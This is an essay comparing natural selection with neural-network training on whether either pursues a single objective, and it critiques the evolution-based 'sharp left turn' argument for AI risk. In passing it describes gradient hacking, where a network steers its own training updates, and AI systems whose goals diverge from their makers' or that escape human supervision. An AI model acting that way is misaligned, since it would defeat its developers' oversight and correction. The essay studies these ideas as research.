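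The changing contexts of alleles matter more to the question of a single objective than whether alleles are causes. For example, the S allele and an allele for playing Hawk both lower their own fitness as they spread.

### A larger share of fewer copies

"Leaving more copies" can mean having a larger share of the gene pool or a larger number of copies. The two always rise and fall together in a population of constant size, but if the size changes, an allele can gain in one and lose in the other.

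Take the driving allele that reaches 90% of its carriers' offspring and makes those carriers 30% less fertile. Suppose it starts at 1% in a population of 500,000 animals, and nothing makes up for the lost offspring.

| Generation | Population | Share of the driving allele | Copies of the driving allele |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 10 | 404,000 | 11% | 86,000 |
| 16 | 195,000 | 48% | 186,000 |
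| 22 | 28,000 | Nearly 100% | 57,000 |
| 27 | 4,800 | Nearly 100% | 9,500 |

A copy of the driving allele leaves 1.26 copies on average if its carrier also has an ordinary allele, but only 0.7 if the carrier has two driving alleles. The number of copies therefore starts to fall once the allele's share passes about 46%, although its share keeps rising. By generation 27, the driving allele has completely replaced the ordinary one but has fewer copies than it started with. If the population dies out, the number of copies is zero and the share is undefined.

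Selection within a population follows a gene's share of the copies, not the number of copies. The forum post *Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization* questions whether this must be so, since the idea of selection doesn't specify a baseline for comparison. It suggests that success is relative in practice because a species has limited resources. One reply points out that the original derivations use absolute fitness and that, when population size is constant, relative fitness is just another way of writing it. The reply is correct, but the post is also right that the baseline needs a reason.

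The choice of baseline also determines which competitions count. Haig discusses the grey squirrel, which people introduced to Britain and whose DNA has displaced the red squirrel's in most forests there. Because the species don't interbreed, all parts of the red squirrel's genome declined together, including any that might have done well in grey squirrels. He says that supporters of the gene's-eye view can either treat each species' whole gene pool as one "gene" or apply the view only within interbreeding populations. The first option extends the criterion to extinction, but a driving allele can then win in one competition and lose in another. The second gives one answer but doesn't cover which species survive.

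### One criterion, many players

Even if biologists agree to use the share within a population, a shared criterion doesn't imply a shared goal. A chess tournament has one scoring rule, but each player wants a different person to win. The number of games also fixes the total number of points, so the players can't raise it by playing better.

Genes in one body can conflict in this sense. An X-linked gene and an autosomal gene may leave more copies under different behaviors by their carrier, and no single count ranks the two outcomes. Conflict can occur even without different alleles. Haig describes imprinting as a conditional strategy in which an allele acts one way when it comes from a mother and another way when it comes from a father. In a population where all mice have the same alleles of *Igf2* and *Igf2r*, the father's copy of *Igf2* still promotes growth while the mother's copy of *Igf2r*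 restrains it. Counting copies would not reveal this conflict because no allele is gaining on another.

Kennedy and Higginson (2025), in *Brinkmanship in intragenomic conflict*, use game theory to study which side prevails when genes in the same body conflict. In their models, genes that risk more harm to that body gain an advantage, because the danger deters countermoves. If a pup's death frees resources for its mother's other offspring, the genes it inherited from her lose less from that death than the genes from its father.

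The strongest defence of the gene's-eye view is its record of predictions. Ågren and Patten (2022) argue in *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing* that the gene's-eye view explained imprinting as a result of conflict between parental genes and produced specific predictions that have mostly held up. Standard population genetics could confirm the basic idea only under narrow assumptions, such as every female mating with exactly two males. Another success is an explanation of why many species have two sexes. Laurence Hurst and W. D. Hamilton proposed in 1992 that separate sexes prevent conflict between the mitochondria of two fusing cells because only one sex passes its mitochondria on. They found separate sexes in groups whose cells fuse during sex, but not in groups that exchange only nuclei.

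Chloroplasts, which carry out photosynthesis in plants, usually come from one parent, as mitochondria do. Ågren and Patten note that the same reasoning should therefore predict conflicts between chloroplasts and the nucleus, but such conflicts seem to be extremely rare.

Knowing which outcome would benefit a gene isn't always enough to predict what will evolve. X chromosomes spend two thirds of their time in females, so many biologists expected X-linked genes to favour females. Patten (2019) found that X-linked mutations that help males and harm females spread more easily than mutations that do the opposite. He had assumed that a male's single copy has as much effect as a female's two, and Frank and Patten later showed that dropping this assumption can reverse the result. Ågren and Patten conclude that an X chromosome has a female-biased "agenda" but may lack the power to achieve it.

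These predictions come from assigning different goals to different genes, so they are good evidence for the gene's-eye view and also evidence against a single goal.

### When is talk of goals justified?

Critics think biologists should avoid talk of goals altogether. The population geneticist Brian Charlesworth wrote in a review that genes "do not 'want' anything", because evolution consists only of changes in the frequencies of variants. Godfrey-Smith calls thinking in terms of little agents a trap, useful in some contexts but hard to stop. Ågren and Patten reply that the language is harmless if biologists then check their reasoning with a mathematical model, which is what Grafen meant by "licensed" anthropomorphism.

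As Ågren and Patten report, Okasha argues that treating an organism as an agent also depends on unity of purpose, meaning that its parts work together towards the same goal, the organism's inclusive fitness. Biologists can often assume this when they study how a bird finds food, but not when they study how much milk a pup demands, because the pup's genes have different interests. In his review of Haig, Okasha finds it nearly inevitable that biologists will treat an organism as a collective of genes with competing interests.

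Haig's strategic gene meets the condition almost by definition, because it includes only copies that gain from the effects they cause. The gene pool as a whole does not, since alleles at a locus increase their shares only at one another's expense. Natural selection, if we think of it as the agent, doesn't meet the condition either, because it favours the driving allele and then the suppressor that removes it. In both cases selection favours whatever is leaving more copies, which a defender could call a single goal, but this describes how selection works rather than a state of the world that it moves towards.

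### Customs are not genes

Gene counting doesn't cover customs. A custom can spread by recruitment while its followers' genes become rarer, so counting gene copies gives the wrong answer about which customs will last.

Dawkins proposed counting copies of cultural traits, which he called memes, as we count copies of genes. This extends the rule that whatever gets copied most becomes common, but "copies" then no longer refers to one kind of thing. Haig is cautious about the comparison. He thinks genes are special because they can accumulate changes without limit and still copy themselves accurately, which makes it useful to treat them as strategists. Human culture seems open-ended in the same way, but he notes that researchers dispute what its units of inheritance are, or whether it has any.

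## Does AI training pursue a single objective?

A single step of AI training mostly avoids the conflicts that arise between genes, because engineers write down an objective in advance and a computer adjusts the whole network to improve it. This is much less true of the full training process that a current model goes through before release.

### One number for every parameter

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns inputs into outputs. Engineers choose a loss function that gives lower values to better outputs. Language models are first trained in a stage called pretraining, where the loss is high if the network assigned a low probability to the word that came next in a text.

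Gradient descent lowers the loss through many small changes. For example, a tiny network might have two parameters, u and v, and output u + 2v when it should output 5. Its loss is (u + 2v − 5)². If both parameters start at zero, the loss is 25, and its slope is −10 for u and −20 for v, so a small increase in either would lower it. Subtracting 0.05 times its slope from each parameter gives u = 0.5 and v = 1, and the loss drops to 6.25. The next step gives u = 0.75 and v = 1.5, with a loss of 1.56, and the parameters approach u = 1 and v = 2, where the loss is zero. The same procedure trains large networks with billions of parameters. It usually estimates the slopes from a random batch of examples at each step, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

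Training therefore adjusts every parameter to lower the same number, the loss. Unlike Y-linked and mitochondrial genes, parameters have no separate routes of transmission. The next version of the network contains all of them, and none becomes more common at another's expense. Training examples can still favor opposite changes to a parameter, as selection in males and females can favor different versions of a shared gene, but the loss averages over the examples with weights that the engineers control.

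### Could part of a network be selfish?

A driving allele spreads by leaving extra copies of itself, but gradient descent does not reward a parameter for copying itself. If a small change to part of a network would lower the loss, the next step makes that change, and no suppressor has to evolve first.

Useless or harmful parts of a network can survive training. Some networks contain units that output zero for every training example, so the loss has no slope with respect to their parameters and gradient descent does not change them, much as old, inactive transposable elements remain in a genome. Engineers often add weight decay, which shrinks all parameters a little at each step, including those of such units. A harmful part can also survive if removing it requires several changes at once and each change alone would raise the loss. A similar barrier may keep the malaria-protecting C allele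 rare.

Reinforcement learning offers a closer parallel. The model tries out responses, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to give those that earned more. Its existing habits therefore affect which responses it can learn from. If it would give a better answer only once in 1,000 attempts, and training samples eight answers to each question, the better answer appears in about 0.8% of groups and can't be reinforced in the rest. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) make the same point about traits in general in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. A trait that no response displays can't spread, however well it would go with reward. A habit can therefore persist by crowding out its rivals, although it doesn't do so by copying itself.

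Some writers on AI safety have also proposed that a capable network could deliberately behave in ways that steer its own training updates, which they call gradient hacking. The effects would resemble those of a selfish gene, but the network would need some model of its own training, whereas the t-haplotype in mice needs only a poison and an antidote.

### Preferences that the loss leaves out

Many parameter settings can have the same loss. In the tiny network, every pair with u + 2v = 5 has a loss of zero, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (−1, 3). Because these pairs have equal loss, which one training reaches depends on where it starts and how it updates the parameters. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent slopes, so here it moves u and v by equal amounts.

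| Method | Start (u, v) | End (u, v) | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 0 |
| Gradient descent | (3, 0) | (3.4, 0.8) | 0 |
| Adam | (0, 0) | (1.67, 1.67) | 0 |

In linear regression with more parameters than data points, gradient descent starting from zero finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared parameters, even though the training objective doesn't reward small parameters. Researchers call this kind of tendency implicit regularization. It matters because large networks can often fit their training data in many ways that give different predictions on new data.

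Step size also affects which solutions training favours. In 2021 David Barrett and Benoit Dherin showed that gradient descent with steps of size η approximately follows the path that infinitely small steps would take on a different loss, the original plus η/4 times the squared length of its gradient. Larger steps therefore favour flatter regions. Random batches have an effect too. Pratik Chaudhari and Stefano Soatto argued in 2018 that SGD, which computes each step from a random batch, generally minimizes an average of some function other than the loss, plus a term that favours spread-out solutions. This function matches the loss only if the noise from the batches is equally strong in every direction, and they found that the noise in real networks is concentrated in a small share of directions. In their account, SGD can keep circulating through regions where the loss is not flat.

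Later experiments suggest that the noise from random batches is less essential than it seemed. In 2021 Jonas Geiping and colleagues removed this noise by training an image classifier on the whole dataset at every step. After several changes, including an explicit penalty on steep slopes, they matched the accuracy of ordinary SGD. This suggests that engineers can write at least some of the implicit preferences into the loss, which would make it more complicated but still a single objective.

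### Updates that follow no objective

Some reinforcement-learning updates are harder to describe as pursuing a single objective, because no function exists that they lower or raise at every step. The oldest example is temporal-difference learning, which predicts how much reward will follow from a given state. After each move, it shifts the prediction for the old state towards a target, which is the reward received plus the prediction for the new state, usually multiplied by a discount slightly below 1. The target changes with the parameters because it includes a prediction, but the update treats it as fixed. *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (2026) explains that the update therefore need not be the gradient of any fixed objective, and may oscillate or diverge.

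*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an example, published by Leemon Baird in 1995, in which an algorithm's predictions grow without limit. A simplified version has six states and no rewards, so every prediction of future reward should be zero. States 1 to 5 lead to state 6, which leads back to itself. One parameter, w, sets the prediction to w in the first five states and to 2w in state 6. If w starts above zero and the discount is 0.9, each of the first five states contributes an update of 0.9 × 2w − w = 0.8w, while state 6 contributes −0.4w. With a step size of 0.01, w grows by 3.6% each time the algorithm goes through all six states and doubles about every 20 rounds, although its correct value is zero.

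This happens because the algorithm updates all six states equally often. A system that learned from states as often as it visited them would spend nearly all its time in state 6, and w would shrink to zero. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, note that temporal-difference learning reliably converges when it learns from its own behaviour and its predictions are linear in the parameters. So an update can reliably converge without following the gradient of any objective. That guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks, yet according to *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most deep reinforcement-learning algorithms use this kind of update to learn their predictions.

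Policy gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The correct update for discounted reward applies the discount twice, giving less weight to rewards that come long after an action and less weight to actions that come late in an episode. Most implementations leave out the second weighting. Nota and Thomas's main result is a proof that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function. They also found that only one of the eight papers behind the algorithms in a popular code library acknowledged the omission.

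In their counterexample, the system moves to a second state with probability p, and otherwise the episode ends. In the second state, it takes an action worth 1 with probability q, and otherwise gets nothing. If the update followed the slope of a single objective, the total change in that objective between two points would be the same by every path. Suppose the discount is 0.5 and both probabilities rise from 20% to 80%. Adding up the slopes that the update follows gives a total of 0.54 if p rises first and 0.36 if q rises first, so the update doesn't follow the slope of any single objective.

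The update can also lead to the worst possible behaviour. In another of their examples, a system chooses between two actions at each stage, with the same probabilities every time. The better action gains 2 more than the other at the first choice. At the second, it gains 4 less immediately but leads to a much larger reward later. Always taking the better action yields a total of 99, and always taking the other yields −99. With a discount of zero, the update adds up the immediate differences, 2 − 4 = −2, and pushes the system towards −99. The correct update would push it towards 99, because the omitted weighting removes the second choice from the sum.

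These examples are extreme because practitioners usually set the discount close to 1. In the example with two choices, the gap between the paths shrinks from 0.18 to 0.0036 when the discount rises from 0.5 to 0.99. *Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch* (2025) shows that the gap between the usual update and the true gradient generally shrinks in proportion to the discount's distance from 1. At a discount of exactly 1, the usual update is the true gradient of total reward. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2025) reports that recent work on language models uses a discount of 1, so the problem largely disappears there.

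### A reward and the update computed from it

Language models can follow an objective other than the one their engineers wrote down. GRPO, a common training method that researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, samples a group of answers to a question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

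The division looks like harmless rescaling, but it changes the objective. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works out what happens when each answer is simply right or wrong and the groups are large. If p is the chance of a right answer, the method without the division raises the average of p, while GRPO raises the average of 2 arcsin √p. Both scores rise with p, so they agree about any single question. They can disagree when the same parameters have to serve many questions:

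| | Before | After | Change in success rate | Change in GRPO's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 50% | 60% | +10 points | +0.20 |
| Question 2 | 5% | 1% | −4 points | −0.25 |
| Average | 27.5% | 30.5% | +3 points | −0.02 |

GRPO gives more weight to very easy and very hard questions, where a small change in the model's success rate p changes its score a lot. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) instead interprets the division by the standard deviation of rewards as an adaptive step size. The two interpretations are compatible, since taking larger steps on some questions gives them more weight.

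The division can also bias a model's answers. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) considers models that state the probability of an uncertain event and receive a reward that is highest, on average, for stating the true probability. GRPO pushes these models towards overconfident predictions, which an engineer would not expect from the reward function alone. The same method without the division is approximately unbiased.

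### Networks trained against each other

Sometimes two networks have opposite objectives. In a generative adversarial network, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, one network produces images and the other tries to tell them from real ones. The simplest version of such a contest has one parameter on each side. One side changes x to lower xy, and the other changes y to raise it. If both take a step of size η at the same time, then

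new x = x − ηy

new y = y + ηx

Squaring and adding these shows that x² + y², the squared distance from the resting point at (0, 0), grows by a factor of 1 + η² at every step. With η = 0.1, it grows by 1% per step and is 2.7 times as large after 100 steps. The pair spirals outwards even though each side always takes the best small step for itself, much as a population can circle forever in a rock-paper-scissors game.

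Engineers have found ways to control this. If the two sides take turns, the pair stays within a bounded region. If each side calculates its step from where both would be one step later, the squared distance is multiplied by 1 − η² + η⁴, or about 0.99, so the pair spirals inwards. DeepMind's StarCraft player AlphaStar (2019) trained against a league of opponents that included its own earlier versions, partly so that it wouldn't lose the ability to beat old strategies. These methods help control the contest, but they don't turn it into one loss that both sides lower. In image generation, diffusion models, which typically train one network on one loss, have since largely replaced adversarial networks.

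### Several stages and many raters

A current language model also goes through several kinds of training. DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 model describes a typical sequence. DeepSeek first trained a pretrained model on worked examples of reasoning. It then used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, with a reward that also included the proportion of the reasoning written in the right language. Next, it trained the model on a large set of selected responses. A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. The language reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the reasoning easier to read.

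Adding two rewards with fixed weights gives a single objective, but training in successive stages doesn't. Suppose pretraining leaves a parameter at 0, a later stage's loss is lowest at 10, and each step of that stage closes a tenth of the remaining gap. The parameter is at about 6.5 after 10 steps and about 9.9 after 50. The result depends on when the engineers stop, which neither loss specifies. Engineers often add a penalty for departing from the earlier model, which makes the later objective depend on the outcome of the earlier stage. Staged training is more like the history of the peppered moths than like the Hawk–Dove game, because the target changes from one period to the next, but an observer can state each target without knowing what the model will do.

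Companies also publish descriptions of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models. Anthropic says it uses the constitution at several stages, including to produce training data. In practice, the training objective comes from the examples that people or models write with such a document in mind, and from the grades they give. The document itself isn't a loss function, since no formula converts it into a number, and Claude is meant to make an overall judgement when the constitution's priorities conflict.

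Preference training is the stage meant to reduce people's judgements to one number. Raters pick the response they prefer from each pair, and engineers train a network, called a reward model, to score responses so that preferred ones tend to score higher. The language model then learns to produce responses with high scores. If raters disagree, the reward model has to combine their judgements into a single score.

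In 2023, Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved that the standard way of fitting these scores ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count. If raters compare all pairs equally often, a response ranks higher the more often it wins across all its comparisons. Suppose 55% of raters rank three responses X, Y, Z in that order, and 45% rank them Y, Z, X. Y wins 72.5% of its comparisons and X wins 55%, so Y ranks first even though most raters prefer X.

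| Response | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Wins against Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Y | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Z | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

The reward model puts Y first, although most raters prefer X to each of the others. If the raters had never seen Z, X would have come first. The ranking of X and Y therefore depends on which other responses the company included, and the pairwise choices alone don't show that there are two groups of raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest predicting a range of scores for each response instead of one, which makes the disagreement visible, but someone still has to decide how to resolve it.

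The language model trained on these scores does have one objective. It just needn't match what any rater, or the majority, wanted.

### When selection and gradient descent coincide

Despite these differences, selection and gradient descent can be nearly the same process. Imagine an asexual parent with two offspring, each with a small random mutation, of which one becomes the next parent. Let g be the slope of fitness, and let m₁ and m₂ be the mutations. If selection is weak, the chance that the first offspring is chosen is about

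½ + k × g · (m₁ − m₂)

where k is the strength of selection and the dot picks out the part of the difference that lies along the slope. Averaged over all possible mutations, the lineage then moves by

2kσ² × g

where σ² is the variance of mutations in each direction. So on average it takes a step straight uphill, as gradient descent would on a loss equal to minus fitness, with 2kσ² as the step size.

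The result needs strong conditions:

- Fitness is a fixed function of the genome, whatever the rest of the population is doing.
- The genome is a fixed list of continuous numbers.
- Mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction.
- One lineage survives at a time, with no recombination.

The argument also roughly works for large populations if genes mix completely, fitness stays fixed and mutations stay tiny. Even then, natural selection matches gradient descent only on average. With a million parameters, a typical mutation moves the lineage by about 1,000σ in a nearly random direction, with only a small uphill bias. Gradient descent calculates all million slopes using about as much compute as a few runs of the network.

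Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, reach a similar equivalence, in the limit, for a class of algorithms based on a standard model from population genetics. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, goes further and writes natural selection, SGD, Adam and many other methods in one form:

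change in parameters = M × f + b + ξ

Here f is the force, usually the slope of performance, and the metric M rescales it. The bias b includes effects such as momentum, which keeps an update moving in its recent direction, and ξ is noise. The first term comes from the Price equation, because the covariance of a trait with fitness equals the trait's variance times the slope of fitness on the trait. If a trait has a variance of 4 and each extra unit raises relative fitness by 0.05, selection shifts its average by 0.2 per generation. The variation in a population therefore scales the change, as the step size does in gradient descent, although engineers choose the step size.

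Frank describes the law as a notation for dividing up change. It therefore fits processes with one objective, several or none, and can't show which kind a process is. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, calls it "taxonomic rather than generative", because it breaks algorithms into parts without showing which algorithms could be real evolution. He proves that SGD faithfully simulates an asexual population, modeled as many small lineages, if one adds a particular amount of random drift. The variance of the drift must equal the variance from mutation minus any increase in the variation within each lineage. Adam is a faithful simulation only after a change to its momentum.

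Grimmer's result is more informative, since an algorithm can fail his test. But he lets the fitness function change every generation, so even a faithful match with SGD doesn't imply a fixed objective. His proof also assumes asexual reproduction, where offspring inherit whole genomes, so it doesn't cover Moran's example, in which good combinations are broken up, or meiotic drive, or conflict between mothers' and fathers' genes. The simpler derivation with two offspring doesn't cover the Hawks and Doves either, because it requires fixed fitness. Selection matches ordinary gradient descent on a fixed loss only where it already has a single objective, so the equivalence can't be used to argue that selection has one in general.

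Soubki and colleagues use the Price equation more practically, to track traits that the reward doesn't specify. They treat a model's possible responses as a population and define a response's fitness as its probability after an update divided by its probability before. Suppose 20% of responses agree with a hint from the user, and an update makes each of those 8% more likely and every other response 2% less likely. The share that agrees rises to 21.6%, and this increase of 0.016 equals the covariance between agreement and fitness.

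They tested this on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a user's suggestion, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in tests. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, or when training included no suggestions, wrong suggestions had almost no effect by the end. The sum of the covariances over 100 updates was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

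Soubki and colleagues call such traits hitchhikers, but the reward did favour this one indirectly, because with four options, copying a suggestion that is right half the time beats guessing. Their simulations provide a cleaner case, where a trait with no effect on reward still spread because it was more common among good answers. They also point out that the equation accounts for changes but doesn't forecast them, since calculating a response's fitness requires the updated model.

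## What follows for the argument from evolution to AI?

Some writers on AI safety treat human evolution as a warning about AI training. They argue that gradient descent shapes neural networks as natural selection shaped human minds, so what happened to human motives might also happen to the motives of AI systems. Defenders of this analogy usually assume that selection had one exact objective. Much of their argument, though not all of it, works without that assumption.

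### The argument and its premises

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky lists reasons to expect a catastrophe from AI. In point 16 he argues that even long training on an exact loss function won't give a system that function as its goal. His evidence is that "Humans don't explicitly pursue inclusive genetic fitness", although selection had optimized their ancestors "very strictly around this one thing and nothing else" (point 21). In point 15 he writes that people departed from fitness long after farming began, when contraception and other technologies arrived in a burst that was very fast by evolutionary standards. He likewise expects fast gains in AI abilities to break many safeguards at once.

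Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares expects an AI system's abilities to outrun its alignment, meaning the match between its goals and the ones its makers intended. He calls the moment when this happens the "sharp left turn", and compares it to human evolution. Apes ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good, and they couldn't have reasoned about fitness. Humans can, but they didn't start eating and mating for the sake of fitness. "Instead, they invent condoms", Soares writes. Many different tasks teach an AI system the same lessons about accurate reasoning, and false beliefs lead to failures that training corrects. Nothing similar corrects a wrong goal that happens to produce good behaviour in every training example.

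Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the argument in chapter four of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu quote them as writing that a mature AI's preferences will be "practically impossible to predict", much as nobody could have foreseen ice cream from the conditions in which human appetites evolved. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, so they have a stake in the question.

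The argument has four premises:

1. Natural selection optimized our ancestors for one exact quantity, inclusive fitness.
2. The minds that resulted don't have that quantity as their goal.
3. What people want led to high fitness in ancestral conditions, and stopped doing so when human abilities suddenly grew.
4. AI training resembles natural selection in whatever respects produced this outcome.

Premise 1 requires a single exact objective. Premise 3 relies on the same objective, because we can say that people departed from fitness only if fitness means the same thing before and after the change.

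Defenders of the argument draw a weak conclusion and a strong one. The weak conclusion is that a trained system need not adopt its training objective as its own goal. The strong conclusion is that when the system's abilities jump, its behaviour will by default diverge catastrophically from what its makers wanted. Many critics accept the weak conclusion and reject the strong one.

### Fitness or traits?

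Critics of premise 1 argue that selection favours particular traits, and that fitness only measures how strongly it favours them. Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths breeds from all 36 moths that have two pale alleles, 36 of the 48 that have one, and 8 of the 16 that have none. The frequency of the pale allele rises from 0.60 to 0.675, and each pale copy leaves on average 1.38 times as many copies as a dark one. The breeder is selecting for pale wings, and it would be odd to say he is optimizing the moths' fitness. The arithmetic is the same when birds, rather than a breeder, determine which moths breed.

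*The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, applies this to people. The optimist argues that if we describe nature as we describe a farmer, selection optimized people to mate, hunt, gather, find allies and avoid disease. People still want to do most of these things, so they got the goals that selection favoured.

This reply could have been proved wrong, even though anyone can list the favoured traits afterwards. For example, it would have failed if most people had stopped caring about their children once they became rich. But it describes the past better than it predicts the future, since selection can favour a trait in one period and its opposite in the next.

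### Contraception and sperm banks

The same critics doubt premise 3. Babies need years of care, so parents have always been able to limit their families through neglect, and some foraging societies have practised infanticide. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, tend to have smaller families than farmers, for whom children are useful labour. On this account, people have always weighed children against other things, and contraception changed only the terms of that trade-off. In a 2022 survey of adults in Michigan, 22% neither had nor wanted children. Most of the others had or wanted them, though some were undecided.

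Infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception, however, because the mother has already spent energy on the pregnancy and faced its dangers. Sperm banks are even harder for the critics to explain. Some donors have fathered hundreds of children with little effort. A man with two children who fathered 200 more this way would have 101 times as many offspring, yet almost no men try.

Critics answer that our ancestors had no sperm banks, so selection couldn't have favoured using them. This explains the behaviour, but the critics still concede premise 2, because people don't make fitness their goal even when they understand it and have an easy way to increase it. Doubts about the definition of fitness don't help them, because donating would raise a man's number of offspring, his inclusive fitness and his alleles' share of the next generation, except for the alleles in his mitochondria.

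### A moving target in Go

A defender of the analogy argued that changing targets are common in AI training too. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, learned partly by playing against versions of itself, and a trick that beats weak opponents stops earning reward once every opponent can counter it. A critic replied that AlphaGo was always rewarded for winning, whereas bacteria may benefit from making a toxin at one time and from not making it at another.

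The defender seems right about this. Making a toxin is a tactic, like an opening in Go, and leaving more descendants corresponds to winning. The scores also behave alike. A program that plays against itself wins half its games however strong it becomes, just as the invasion fitness of a resident type stays at zero.

The more important difference is in the information the learner receives. AlphaGo's training included the result of each game, and one of its networks learned to predict that result from the board. A brain receives no signal of lifetime reproductive success while it learns. A network is therefore more likely to represent its training criterion than a brain is to represent fitness, though it may still not pursue that criterion. The defender suspected that AlphaGo was mostly a collection of habits suited to different positions.

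### Did evolution succeed?

Jacob Cannell rejects the premise that humans are a failure. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he measures a species' success by the number of copies of its genes, and estimates that humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical species of great ape. In his view, it doesn't matter that many individuals ignore their fitness, because the species has been so successful. He adds that if intelligence usually led a species to abandon reproduction, we might expect to find ruins of civilizations built by earlier species that died out.

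Commenters objected that selection raises an allele's share of the gene pool, not its number of copies, so an allele can spread even if it drives the species extinct. Cannell replied that extinction can't sensibly count as success and that selection between species matters too.

The example of the driving allele showed that the objection to his measure is a good one. Another commenter pointed out that anyone can take an extreme result of a search and declare that the search was for that result. But the claim that humans failed by evolution's standard has a similar weakness if the person making it chooses the measure after seeing birth rates fall. The comparison with a species also offers little comfort to people who fear one dominant AI system, because a species can survive even if some members ignore reproduction, as others make up for them.

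### Different machinery

Quintin Pope, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, argues that human abilities jumped for reasons that don't apply to AI. Selection adjusts the genome slightly once per generation, while each brain learns throughout life. At two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, and most of what it learned disappears when it dies. Culture let people pass some of it on. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of this learning survives, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as selection does. AI developers already put most of their computation into training one large network, so they have no comparable waste to recover. Pope accepts that AI systems doing AI research could still speed up progress, but thinks the change would be less abrupt.

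He also denies that contraception shows what happens when a trained system meets new conditions. Each brain learns from its own surroundings, so ancient and modern people are products of separate training runs. This is a strong objection to premise 3. It does not undermine premise 2, because neither run produced a brain that pursues fitness.

Barnett and colleagues add that selection can change only the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and none of what the organism learns, whereas gradient descent adjusts the whole network. They think training is more like bringing up a child. A child raised in a culture that condemns lending at interest will very probably grow up to condemn it too. This comparison also has a weakness, because a child starts with evolved drives and a new network doesn't.

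In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky anticipated this kind of reply, that gradient descent has "less of an information bottleneck", and complained that readers who made it were dismissing the only known case of an outer process producing general intelligence. But one case can't show which of its features caused the result. To apply the case to AI, a defender of the argument has to argue that the mechanism is the same, and the critics have found large differences.

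### Breeding as an alternative

Engineers choose the training data and the rewards, so several critics compare them to animal breeders. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* points out that people have bred loyal dogs and meaty livestock. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has suggested that people carefully bred for friendliness would probably stay friendly across today's range of human abilities, though the method might fail far beyond that range. A breeder can also name the desired trait in advance, so the objective is much clearer than fitness.

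Breeding can still go wrong, as it did with the hens that injured their cagemates. A defender of the original analogy used the tiger's coat to explain why. Deer and other prey can't easily tell orange from green, so tigers evolved a coat that hides them from prey but is conspicuous to humans. Developers may likewise shape only the features that their tests detect. The optimist answers that engineers can supply billions of examples of the behaviour they want, while natural selection depends only on who leaves more descendants. More examples do leave fewer features unchecked, but only if the engineers know which examples to include.

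In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich use domestication to answer a different argument, Dan Hendrycks's claim that AI systems will themselves undergo natural selection as companies compete, and become selfish as a result. They reply that people decide which systems to keep, and can favour docile ones as farmers did. They agree with Hendrycks about systems that "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision. Selection would then act on AI systems directly, with no designer to choose the target.

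### From the weak claim to the strong one

Some defenders say they need only the weak claim. Human drives range from blinking, where the drive and the act are the same, to curiosity and the fear of death, which leave people to reason about how to act. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease. Then people with the same drives as their ancestors learned how diseases spread, and they eradicated smallpox less than two centuries after the first vaccine. An AI system with abstract drives could similarly begin to do things that its makers never saw in training. This argument works whether selection had one objective, several or none.

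Critics reply that ancient people would have understood the wish to end a disease, even if the methods seemed like magic. People would generally be pleased if AI systems extended their drives in the same way, but only if those drives were good to start with. It therefore matters how precisely developers must specify them. The pessimist in the dialogue supposes that a survivable future requires 100 bits of precise specification, or roughly a one in 10³⁰ chance of getting there by luck. The optimist thinks that an approximation might keep most of the value. We can't tell from human evolution which of them is right.

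A January 2025 review, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, traces part of the disagreement to how much autonomy or supervision each side expects AI systems to have. How much supervision they will have seems a more useful question than whether training resembles evolution, because developers can correct a supervised system before a bad drive does much harm.

### Testing the argument against three findings

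If selection has a single objective, premise 1 is true and the human case supports the weak claim, including Yudkowsky's point that an exact objective doesn't help. The strong claim still depends on premise 4, which Pope, and Barnett and colleagues, dispute for reasons unrelated to fitness.

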